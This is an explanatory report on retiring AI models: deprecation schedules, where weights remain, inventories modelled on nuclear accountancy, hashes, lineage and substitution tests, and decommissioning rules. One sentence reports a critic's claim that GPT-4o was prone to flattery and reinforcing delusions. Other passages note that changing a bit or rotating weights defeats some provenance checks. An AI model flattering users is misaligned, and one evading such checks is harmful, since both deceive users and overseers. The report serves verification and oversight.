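# Oversight and Verification of AI Systems at Retirement

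## What it means to retire an AI system

An operator retires an AI system when it stops offering or using the system. Companies do this routinely when a newer model needs the computers that an older one occupies, and they set a date after which the older model will no longer be available. Most customers need to know only that date, but someone who has to be sure that a system is out of action must also find out which copies of it existed, which have stopped running, what the operator erased or kept, and whether anyone could restart or rebuild it. Decommissioning is the wider process of taking a system out of use and dealing with its weights, data, access rights and records. It involves a prover, who claims to have complied, and a verifier, who checks the claim.

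### Models, copies and systems

A trained model is stored as a set of files. Most of the data in them is the weights, the learned numbers that the model's code uses to turn an input into an output. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during and after training. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference, and it requires the operator to load the weights into the memory of a computer, usually one with specialised chips. Retirement in the everyday sense stops inference but leaves the files in place, where anyone with access can copy them.

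Who has that access depends on how the developer released the model. With a hosted model, the developer or a partner keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests through an API (a programming interface). With a downloadable model, the developer publishes the weights and anyone can run them. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten major developers and counted three (Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI) as open in this sense. The developer of a downloadable model can take down its own copy but can't shut down other people's. TecAdmin (2026), a site of how-to guides for system administrators, recommends open models because a model on your own server never gets retired. Copies outside the developer's control also make retirement difficult to verify.

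A hosted model may be available on several platforms with different retirement dates. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the public schedule for its Claude models, the listed dates apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service on Google Cloud set their own dates.

A model also differs from a system built on it. The system adds an interface, instructions, filters and often tools, and thousands of systems can use the same model. Whether a model is "retired" can therefore depend on which product one means. On 1 September 2026, GitHub dropped Claude Opus 4.5 from most of Copilot, its coding assistant (GitHub, 2026). Anthropic continued to serve the model to its own customers and announced its retirement only on 23 November, setting the date for 22 January 2027. This can also happen within a single company. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring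 GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026 but would keep it in the API. OpenAI now plans to close the last dated text versions there eleven months later, on 14 January 2027.

### Deprecation, retirement, withdrawal, recall and deletion

Deprecation is a provider's announcement that it will retire a model, usually with a date. Retirement is the point at which the provider stops offering or using the model, whatever happens to the weights. Terminology varies by company. At Anthropic, a deprecated model still works, but requests to a retired one fail. OpenAI calls retirement "shutdown". GitHub described models it had already removed as deprecated. Google Cloud describes a retired model as "permanently deactivated", which in practice refers to customers' loss of access and support rather than to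 the model itself.

Withdrawal is the unscheduled removal of a system because the operator has found something wrong or an authority has ordered it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an example. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It responded by switching both off for every customer. There was no notice period. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, though the letter gave no specifics. The withdrawal was not permanent, and by early December Anthropic again listed both models as active, with retirement no sooner than June 2027.

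Recall goes further than withdrawal because it also covers copies or products that other people already have, though statutes define both words more strictly. Deletion means erasing the weights or data. None of the other four words implies deletion, which is why a provider can undo a retirement. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT once, in August 2025, but brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder.

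### Notice periods and the retirements of late 2026

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest possible shutdown dates, and Google promises to tell users the exact date in advance but doesn't specify how far in advance. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of how software projects cope with retirements, puts Google's minimum notice for previews at two weeks. However, Google announced the end of Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 26 February 2026 and shut it down eleven days later, on 9 March.

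The table lists the main text models that the three companies retired or scheduled to retire between October 2026 and January 2027. Dates after 5 December are plans. Google's entries come from its release notes, as collected in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, and the October closure comes from TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

| Date | Provider | Models | Notice | Requests afterwards |
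|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI | o3-mini, o4-mini | 184 days | Fail |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61 days | Fail |
| 1 December 2026 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 days | Go to newer models |
| 11 December 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5, o3 | 183 days | Fail |
| 15 December 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 14 days | Go to Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 14 January 2027 | OpenAI | Dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 92 days | Fail |
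| 22 January 2027 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 days | Fail |

These schedules can change. On 18 September Google wrote that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would run "until further notice", then gave notice for Pro and Flash on 2 November. Gemini 4 Argon will be rerouted nine weeks after its general release. OpenAI gave three months' notice for its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions, which matches its minimum for specialised variants rather than the six months for generally available models.

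The last column of the table matters most for verification. When requests to a retired model fail, an outsider can send one and read the error. This confirms that the public service no longer offers a model under that name, but reveals nothing about the weights. The test does not work when requests are rerouted, because a request for Gemini 2.5 Pro still gets an answer, now from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google documents the change and bills at the newer model's rates, so customers who read the documentation know about it. Someone who did not trust the documentation would have to tell the two models apart by their behaviour.

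A working application does not show that the old model is still running. Kim examined code changes on GitHub in which projects moved away from retired models, and estimated that 82 percent of them came after the shutdown date, with a median delay of 39 days. Not all of those projects had broken. Among the confirmed late moves in a hand-checked sample, coders classed 40 percent as repairs to live software and 45 percent as planned changes with no breakage mentioned. Some failures were invisible from outside. Kim describes a dog-breed identifier that returned "Golden Retriever" for every picture after its model was shut down.

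### The ladder of end states

The weights still exist somewhere after the shutdown date. Their possible conditions can be sorted into four end states, ordered by how much the operator claims.

| End state | Condition of the weights | What the operator claims |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Running, for a limited group | Nobody outside the group can use the model |
| Archived weights | Stored and not running | Nobody is using the model now, and the stored copy is intact |
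| Sealed weights | Stored under a lock or seal that the owner cannot open alone or unnoticed | Nobody can use the model without another party agreeing or finding out |
| Destroyed weights | Erased | No copy exists anywhere |

Restricted access is more common than the word "shutdown" suggests. OpenAI defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests "through the standard API", but says some developers may be able to keep using it by buying dedicated capacity. An outsider can check whether the standard API still accepts requests by sending one, but would need the operator's access records to check whether the group of remaining users is as small as the operator says.

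The owner of an archived model claims that the model is idle and that the saved copy is intact. Verifying that the model is idle requires evidence about computers, since any machine with enough memory could be running it. The owner can test whether the copy is intact by loading it. Anthropic has committed to archiving by promising to keep the weights of its retired models. An owner can return an archived model to service at any time, and Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again one day.

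Sealing also involves a promise that the system will stay sealed, so a single inspection cannot verify it. Someone has to inspect the seal again or hold one of the keys. None of the three companies lists sealing or destruction as a stage in its models' lifecycle.

Destruction is the hardest claim to support because it must hold for every place a copy might be. A verifier can watch an operator wipe a disk and be certain about that disk, but other copies may exist elsewhere. Even if every copy is destroyed, someone could reproduce the model's abilities by training another model or through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

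A higher rung is not always better. A researcher who wants to repeat an old experiment needs the archive, and so does a court that may have to examine what a model did. The right end state depends on why the system is being retired.

### Who needs proof, and how much

Companies retire most AI systems because of cost. Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new ones, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* cited reliability and a simpler choice of models as the reasons for a batch of closures announced in April 2026. In these cases, the customer is the verifier and wants a date and an accurate account of what will happen on it. A public notice and an error message are enough proof. Only customers who would like the model back have a stake in whether the weights are kept.

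If a model is retired so that another can replace it, the customer also wants to know which model is now answering. A bank that tested its software on one model has reason to care if another takes over under the old name. It needs evidence from a reliable version record or from its own tests, run before and after the change.

When a model is retired because it caused harm, people who never signed a contract with the operator also have a stake. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that GPT-4o's training had made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that the users campaigning to save it were evidence of the problem. OpenAI said it removed the model from ChatGPT because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. If harm had been the reason, removing it from one app would have achieved little while the same weights remained available through the API or in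 a version that a customer had fine-tuned (trained further on its own data). A regulator or an injured user would need evidence about every channel and would want the operator to preserve the model and its logs, so destroying them quickly could hurt the people it was meant to protect.

When a legal order requires the retirement, the authority that issued the order checks compliance against the order's wording. The June directive to Anthropic concerned access, including access by foreign employees, so the company could comply without erasing anything. A customer whose request failed that evening could confirm that the public service was off, but not whether an engineer inside the company could still use the models. Checking that requires internal access logs and probably a sworn statement from someone who faces a penalty if it is false.

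Verifying retirement would be most demanding under an international agreement. If two rival states each promised to give up a dangerous model, each would assume the other had a motive to keep a copy, and no court above them could punish a false declaration. Assurances from a company or government would therefore count for little. Each state would want to use its own inspectors and instruments, but would refuse to let the other's inspectors take the weights. In practice, verification would need to detect a hidden copy soon enough for the other state to respond.

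### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors judge whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. Both tests also apply to AI.

Suppose a company declares three copies of a retired model: one on the servers that ran it, one in backup storage and one on a research cluster. A verifier visits each location, computes a fingerprint of the files (a short code that changes if the contents do) and confirms that the declared copy is there. The declaration is correct but incomplete, because a fourth copy remains on a contractor's machine from a test the year before. The company may have hidden it, or everyone involved may have forgotten it. If the company then wipes its three copies while the verifier watches, those deletions are genuine, but the contractor can still run the model.

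A verifier can check the three copies in three visits, but the search for an undisclosed fourth has no clear end because it could be in a location nobody has listed. This hardly matters to a customer planning a migration, who only needs a correct notice, but for a treaty partner it is most of the verification work. Incomplete accounting is also a bigger problem for weights than for nuclear material. If inspectors account for three-quarters of a stock of plutonium, a quarter is missing, but a company that erases three of four copies of a model still has the whole model.

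## Listing the models, copies and data to be accounted for

An inventory is a declared list of models, copies, data and deployments, with enough detail on each line for a verifier to check it against evidence from another source. Somebody would have found the contractor's forgotten copy by comparing the company's inventory with the contractor's own files.

The procedure has four steps. First, the operator declares what it holds on a fixed date, because copies are created and deleted over time and nobody can refute an undated list. The operator or the verifier then identifies each item, usually by computing a fingerprint of the file and noting its location. Next, the verifier reconciles the list with records made for another purpose, such as a cloud provider's bills. This is the only step that tests whether the list is complete. Finally, someone investigates every mismatch until it is explained.

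### What belongs on the inventory

| Item | What the entry should state | Possible independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Version, fingerprint, file format, location | Storage bills, download logs |
| Checkpoints | Training run, date, location | Job records from the training cluster |
| Backups | Date, medium, expiry date | The backup software's catalogue |
| Derivative models | Parent model, method, current holder | Fine-tuning job records, lineage tests |
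| Training data | Source, version, location | Contracts with data suppliers |
| Logs of prompts and outputs | Period, location, retention rule | Storage bills, privacy notices |
| Deployments at customers and cloud resellers | Who holds the weights and under what contract | The partner's records, test requests |
| Access credentials | Holder, what they open, expiry date | Sign-in and key-management logs |

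Checkpoints from the last days of training are easy to overlook. They may be nearly as capable as the final model, but they often sit in research folders that the people running the product never see. Credentials are also easy to overlook. Anyone with the right one can make a new copy, so a list of files goes out of date quickly without a list of who holds credentials.

Derivative models are harder to list because other people make them. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing downloadable models, had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. It lets publishers name the parent of each model but doesn't check what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier measurement showing that more than 60 percent of models on the site name no parent.

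Resellers are another gap, since some have no contract with the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 "shadow APIs", services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models for users in places where the developer doesn't sell access. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the study was finished. A developer that compiled its list of deployments from signed agreements would miss all of them. Most of them probably don't have the weights of the models they advertise, but their customers may still believe they are using a model after it has been retired.

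### Nuclear material accountancy

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has the most developed inventory system of this kind. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

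The basic document in nuclear material accounting is the physical inventory listing. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes it as a complete, itemised list of the nuclear material at a facility. It gives the type, quantity, exact location and form of each item (pellets, powder, gas or solution) and any changes since the last report. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* also provides for an initial report, inventory change reports, material balance reports and special reports.

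Inspectors combine these documents into a material balance:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30. Its books then show 90 kilograms. Staff measure what is there and find 89.4, so 0.6 kilograms is unaccounted for. The gap may come from scale errors or material stuck inside pipes rather than theft, so inspectors ask whether it is bigger than such causes can explain. The calculation only works if staff measure the closing stock, because a plant that copied the figure from its books would report a gap of zero every year.

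Nuclear material accountancy relies on plutonium not appearing out of nowhere, but an engineer can make new copies of a model's weights without bringing anything into the building. Accounting for a model therefore requires counting each time it was copied, and the accuracy of that count depends on the copying records.

Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA verification tools, for both model development and computing power. She judged them on technical difficulty, the institutions they would need, political support and how soon they could be introduced. Her equivalent of the physical inventory listing is a "Hardware Inventory Report", in which a developer or data-centre operator would confidentially declare its chips, processors, circuit boards, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Hardware suits nuclear-style accounting better than model weights do, because a chip is in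 one place at a time and an inspector can count it.

She rates the idea's feasibility as low because someone would need the power to compel companies to report, and no central verification body for AI exists. Even with such a body, a hardware report would be of limited use at retirement. It would help inspectors work out where a large model could run, which is part of checking essential equipment, but not what is on the disks. A model with seven billion parameters (individual weights) takes up about 15 gigabytes, so a single storage drive on the list could hold dozens of copies or none.

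Two of Krawec's other equivalents of IAEA measures may do more to make the inventory complete. The first is a public database of news reports, company announcements, research papers and social media posts about AI models. She rates it as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA's internal version collects new items twice a day, and analysts check them by hand. At retirement, such a database could reveal a press release about a customer's private deployment that was missing from the developer's list. The second is voluntary reporting by developers, which she rates as moderately feasible. Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's effectiveness to comparing what states declare with what inspectors measure and what outsiders publish.

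### Hashes

To compare a list with evidence, the verifier needs a way to tell whether two files contain the same model. The simplest is to compare their cryptographic hashes, the file fingerprints mentioned earlier, which are computed from every bit of a file. SHA-256, a common type, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Identical files always have the same hash, and there is no known practical way to construct a different file that matches it. An operator can therefore publish the hash of a retired model without revealing any weights, and a verifier who later computes the same hash from a file on a backup tape can identify that file as a copy of the model.

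However, changing one bit of a file changes its whole hash. A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but a mismatch doesn't show that they contain different models. An engineer who saves the weights in another format or splits them across more files gets new hashes for a model that behaves as before. Compression also changes the hashes, and developers often compress models by quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed version of Mistral-7B, an open model, with the original, using a measure on which 1 means that the weights point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The compressed copy scored 0.998 and an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. A search by hash finds only unaltered files, so it would have missed the compressed copy, and someone could hide a copy from it by changing a single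 bit.

### Tests of descent

Lineage tests look for similarity that survives such changes. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples the weights at fixed positions, so it compares any two models of the same shape at the same points. For a seven-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes. It then combines four similarity measures into a probability that one model derives from the other. A probability of 0.90 or more counts as a match, and anything from 0.50 to 0.90 is unresolved.

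Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on published models whose makers had documented the parents, comparing each model with eight candidates. The tool picked the right parent for all 13 models in the scored group, and none of 107 wrong pairings reached the threshold. This is a good result, but the sample is small, and zero errors in 107 attempts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 3 percent. Nobody had tried to disguise the models, and Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that deliberately reordering or rotating the weights can defeat three of the four measures.

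The tool can also estimate how much each model contributed to a merger, in which someone blends the weights of several models. One publisher had mixed three models in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered each figure to within 0.011. A retired model that makes up about a third of another model can therefore leave a measurable trace, but the verifier must already have the retired model on a list of suspects.

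Distillation leaves no such trace, because the new model shares no weights with the old one. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a fingerprint that an owner can plant in a model before release, which may make distilled copies traceable. In a test on a small Qwen model, the fingerprint carried over into a distilled copy even when only 5 percent of the 1,000 training examples came from the relevant subject area. Five other planted fingerprints failed in every distillation test. The method can't trace copies of a model that is already in circulation without a fingerprint.

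A verifier who can't obtain a model's weights has to work from its outputs. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares a suspect model's answers with those of up to 100 possible ancestors. The method repeatedly picks the closest candidate and stops when none of those left is significantly closer than the rest. The test collection held 455 models, none larger than three billion parameters. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the method found both in 96 percent of trials and named 2.1 models on average, so it rarely named a model that wasn't an ancestor. Checking the suspect against each candidate separately works less well, since every additional candidate is another chance of a false alarm.

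A retirement order may cover a model and everything made from it but not the model's own parent, so a verifier may need to know which of two related models came first. Similarity alone doesn't show this. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) describes a way to infer the direction from a side effect of fine-tuning. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and later descendants inherit the increase. Given the original examples, the method identified the right parent 74 percent of the time across 25 small family trees. Guessing would have been right about 17 percent of the time in most of them. However, the method assumes that the verifier has every model in the family. If the inventory is incomplete, the true parent may not be among the choices.

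### Tests of which model is answering

Behavioural tests identify the model behind an interface from its replies. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a seller secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights to score how improbable each reply would be if that model had written it. Honest sellers use different settings, which shift the scores of all replies together. The method corrects for this shift, counts the replies that are still very improbable, and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest seller's settings would produce.

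The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent across 26 ordinary honest services. But the test flagged another honest service, which adds its own hidden instructions to each request, in 79 to 99 percent of audits. In further simulations, sellers swapped the model on a tenth of requests. With 200 requests, the test caught at least 69 percent of these sellers in 13 of 16 settings, for less than 16 cents per audit in API charges.

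The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. It also matters most at retirement, when an operator might announce a replacement but keep serving the old model. When the older release answered a tenth of requests, the detection rate ranged from zero to 69 percent, depending on who hosted it and how long the replies were. An operator who had never switched over would be using the old model for every request and should be easier to catch, but Mei and colleagues did not test substitution rates above a quarter of requests. At a quarter, the detection rate was only 7 percent in the worst case.

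Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights, so they must compare its replies with those of a known model. Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, which asks a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to a library from known models. They first set up six services whose true models they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged services running the model they claimed 3 percent of the time and missed 5 percent of substitutions. Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two sets of replies could come from the same source, had a similar false-alarm rate of 4.67 percent but missed 18.67 percent of substitutions.

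Both methods require reference answers from the genuine model. Anyone who expects to search for a retired model should collect those answers before the shutdown, because afterwards only the owner can produce them.

### A ledger that fails to balance

Suppose a company is about to retire a model and has kept a ledger of the model's copies since June. On 1 December a verifier visits every location listed in the ledger as holding a copy and computes hashes.

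| Ledger line | Copies | Locations |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, 1 June | 5 | Archive, two serving clusters, backup, research cluster |
| New copies, June to November | +4 | Second backup, cloud partner, customer, testing contractor |
| Deletions, June to November | −3 | One serving cluster, research cluster, testing contractor |
| Book stock, 30 November | 6 | Archive, one serving cluster, two backups, cloud partner, customer |
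| Hash matches, 1 December | 5 | Archive, one serving cluster, two backups, cloud partner |

Only the customer's copy is unaccounted for. The customer's server holds a model, but the file is about a quarter of the expected size and has the wrong hash. A comparison of the weights gives a similarity close to 1. The customer had compressed the model to run it on cheaper chips and deleted the original file. The verifier records it as a derivative model, so all six copies in the ledger are now accounted for.

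The count is still wrong. At this company every new copy starts as a download from the archive, and the storage provider keeps a log of downloads. There should be four between June and November, but the log lists six. One of the two extra downloads was a restart after a transfer failed. The other was made by the testing contractor's staff, who had set up a second machine and downloaded the model again. The contractor's deletion certificate covers only the first machine. The correct total is 5 + 5 − 3 = 7, and the seventh copy is found during a visit to the contractor.

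The gap in the count led the verifier to a file that the customer was entitled to have. The contractor's second copy caused no gap because nobody had entered it in the ledger. It was discovered only because the storage provider's log listed an extra download. If the contractor's staff had copied the files from their first machine to the second instead of downloading them again, the log would not have shown that download.

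### Public inventories and registers

The AI inventories that governments publish mostly list uses of AI, not copies of models. The US federal government's is probably the largest. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires agencies to list each "use case" once a year as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. If a use in the previous year's inventory has since ended, the agency must list it as retired once. It may then drop the entry, but must never reuse its identification number.

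Under these rules, a system can disappear without a retirement entry in several ways. A system that an agency starts and abandons between two inventories doesn't meet the definition of retired, because it was never in the previous year's list. Agencies may also delete entries that no longer meet the criteria for inclusion, which can look the same as retirement from outside. The permanent number would help a reader tell the difference, but agencies may leave it out of the public version. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that some agencies don't maintain the numbers.

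The form has a field for when a use began, but none for when it ended, which version of a model the agency used, or where any weights are. In a commentary for GovLoop, the consultant Rhonda Farrell argues that governments have concentrated on adopting AI and neglected procedures for the end of a system's life. She proposes adding a ledger of changes and a "bill of materials" for each model, which would bring these lists closer to an inventory in the sense used here.

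European lists have similar fields. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems in which providers must state whether a system is still on the market or in service, and whether it has been recalled. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020, and the Dutch national register has a status for algorithms that are out of use. Each entry describes a system and its purpose, so "out of use" means that an authority has stopped using the system, though a supplier may still run the same model for someone else.

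The US inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, and FedScoop reports that roughly 9 percent of them are retired. ExecutiveGov wrote that the total had more than doubled in a year, while FedScoop calculated an increase of nearly 70 percent. Much of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 after it began including research projects, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use of AI had not changed in any major way. The Department of Justice's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2024 had 241 entries, sixteen times as many as the year before.

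Auditors have repeatedly found gaps in federal agencies' AI inventories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 20 agencies' inventories for 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Only the other five gave comprehensive information on every use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found similar gaps at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active uses as of June 2025, but 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, so the public could have seen at most 61. GAO also found that the internal inventory omitted some of the IRS's uses of AI.

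The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory for 2021 to 2024 and released its first, with seven entries, in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that, for 2021 to 2023, officials believed the agency had nothing to report. OMB now requires an agency that uses no AI to post a notice saying so, so readers can at least tell an empty inventory from a missing one.

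## Taking a system out of use

Once an operator has taken inventory, it can start switching things off. The order of the steps matters because an operator that closes the interface before finding the systems that depend on it will learn about them through complaints.

| Step | Evidence it leaves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | A dated decision with the system, the reason and the person responsible | The decision covers one product while the same model runs in others |
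| Notify | Notices with dates and recipients | The recipient no longer runs the application |
| Find dependent systems | A map of dependencies, compared with request logs | Suppliers use the model without telling their customers |
| Move them | Code changes, tests of the replacement | Teams wait until the old model fails |
| Close interfaces | An error in reply to a test request | A second route to the model stays open |
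| Revoke credentials and permissions | Failed sign-ins with the old credentials | Several systems share one credential |
| Confirm that traffic has stopped | Request logs, records of chip use | The operator stops watching too soon |

### Deciding and giving notice

The reason for a retirement determines how much time there is for the other steps. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers several reasons besides old age, including risks above the level an organisation tolerates and problems it can't fix in time (guidance as copied at myctrl.tools). An operator facing an urgent risk may have to close the interface first and look for dependent systems afterwards, as Anthropic did when it received the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

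A record of a notice proves that the provider sent it, but not that the right person read it. Providers usually send notices to the account that created the access key, and Kim found that this fails when the account belongs to a contractor. Several projects learned of a retirement from an error message. Kim suggests putting the warning in the API's responses, where it would reach the running software.

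### Finding and moving dependent systems

*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a textbook on AI systems that process personal data, divides dependencies into those upstream of the model, such as data feeds, and those downstream, such as dashboards and other programs that use its output. The operator must also trace resources such as databases and licences. Missing one can harm people outside the organisation. For example, if a bank retires a fraud detector but leaves one of its interfaces on, customers could get false alarms about their cards. For critical systems, the chapter recommends briefly running the old and new versions in parallel.

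The best evidence on how well this works is Kim's study of public code on GitHub, in which most moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Kim ran 22 searches combining the names of retired models with words such as "deprecated" and "migrate", covering January 2024 to September 2026. They returned 22,555 code changes in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of these changes to a retirement that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had announced. The timing results come from the 3,933 matched changes that concerned models already shut down.

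Two coders read 300 of the matches and agreed that only 62 percent were real moves away from the model. The others included projects moving to the model and updates to lists of models. These false matches were more common before shutdown dates than after, so correcting for them raised the share of moves made after shutdown from 72 to 82 percent. Only 9 percent of these late moves came within a week of the shutdown, 27 percent within a month and 55 percent within three months.

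Longer notice seems to reduce late moves. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its models, and 89 percent of moves were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and 13 percent were late. But leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting an application rather than changing a model name, which may have encouraged people to plan. And for one OpenAI preview model, 97 percent of the matched changes were late despite six months' notice. Across 13 retirements, the correlation between notice and lateness fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the link was much firmer in an analysis of individual changes.

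Most moves to a replacement model required little new code. The typical application that only sent prompts needed six new lines, but 94 percent of projects had written the model's name into the program itself instead of a settings file. Projects with fine-tuned models added a median of 693 lines, because fine-tuning done on the old model doesn't carry over to its replacement. Experience of an earlier retirement made no detectable difference to whether a project moved in time, although only 85 projects had been through more than one.

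The study covers only projects that named the retired model when describing a code change. Abandoned projects are mostly missing, as is the private software of banks and hospitals. GitHub also limits how many results a search returns, so Kim's counts for busy months are too low. Some "late" projects may have stopped using the model in time and tidied their code afterwards.

### When the old name keeps working

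A provider can avoid a sudden failure for its customers by keeping the retired model's name and sending requests for it to a newer model, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on 1 December. The provider's servers use the model name in each API request to select which weights to run, so the provider only has to change which model the name points to. The customer's code and access key work as before.

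An application may still behave differently after its requests are redirected to a replacement model. Kim found that some replacement models rejected settings that the older ones had accepted, so a redirected request can fail even though the old model's name still works. Other changes are harder to see, such as a reply in a format that the next program misreads. Few developers would notice quickly, since only 4.5 percent of the code changes Kim matched mentioned a test suite for the model's answers. Customers specify a dated version to prevent such changes, and a redirect removes that protection.

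Many APIs return the name of the model that answered, so a customer who records it can spot a switch to another model. However, the provider supplies that name, and checking it independently takes behavioural tests.

Redirection also makes the operator's own records harder to interpret. A log sorted by requested model name would show traffic to the retired model continuing indefinitely, so the operator needs a separate record of which weights handled each request. Researchers lose evidence too, because projects that never break need no repairs to study. Kim found no surge of fixes after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash in June 2026, whereas fixes ran at 25 times their earlier rate in the week after several Anthropic shutdowns. Kim suggests that Google may have shut the model down gradually or that fewer projects depended on it, but a redirect would have produced the same result.

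### Closing access and checking for traffic

Closing the public interface is the easiest step to check from outside. The operator also has to close routes to the system that customers never see, such as test servers and direct connections from another team's software.

Revoking credentials takes more care when the system includes AI agents, which are programs that let a model act through tools. An agent may have permission to read a mailbox or change a database, and this permission remains after the model is retired. If someone later connects the agent's software to a newer model, the agent will still have its old access. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on credentials used by software, warns that shared credentials and inherited permissions can keep "mostly retired" systems running. Revoking a shared credential would also cut off live systems, so the operator first has to give each live system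 its own credential. A failed sign-in with the old credential is better evidence that access has ended than a log entry for the revocation, since some access tokens work until they expire, even after revocation.

The operator then watches for remaining traffic. Each rejected request points to a dependent system that the earlier search missed. The observation period should be longer than the longest gap between two uses, since a job that runs every 90 days has only a one-in-three chance of appearing in a 30-day log. Request logs also miss requests that bypass the monitored endpoint, so the operator should check whether any machine still has the weights loaded in memory and could answer them.

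### What the rules require

GOVERN 1.7 of NIST's framework calls for procedures to decommission AI systems without increasing risk or making the organisation less trustworthy. NIST's *Govern*, the accompanying guidance, warns against indiscriminate deletion because a regulator or investigator may need the system later. It suggests that a decommissioning policy address users' concerns, dependent systems, legal duties and migration to a replacement. It also suggests preserving whatever is needed to run the old system again, including usernames and passwords. Preserving credentials is hard to reconcile with revoking them, so an operator who wants to do both should archive new ones that open only the stored copy.

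NIST describes its suggestions as voluntary and is revising the framework. An organisation could follow GOVERN 1.7 by adopting a good policy, without showing anyone that a particular system had stopped.

Australia's rules for its own government are stricter. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) contains 148 criteria, each either required or recommended, and all seven on decommissioning are required. Statement 40 requires an agency to define which components it is shutting down, analyse the effects and tell the people affected. Statement 41 requires it to keep compliance records, disable the system's dedicated computing resources, and wipe or repurpose the machines. For cloud services, the agency must end the instances and ensure no data remains. The last criterion covers final documentation.

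An addendum on AI agents extends these duties to each agent's processes, memory and tools. It tells agencies to remove or repurpose an agent's logs, while Statement 41 tells them to preserve records, so they need to copy the records before wiping anything. Statement 41 doesn't mention credentials or require a period of monitoring to confirm that the system stays inactive. It also doesn't require an outside check, so the agency verifies its own work unless an auditor decides to review it.

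The EU's AI Act lets authorities force the removal of a system. Article 3 defines withdrawal as a measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as one that aims to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions depend on the measure's aim, so a measure that misses some copies could still count as a recall. Neither definition requires anyone to erase the system's weights.

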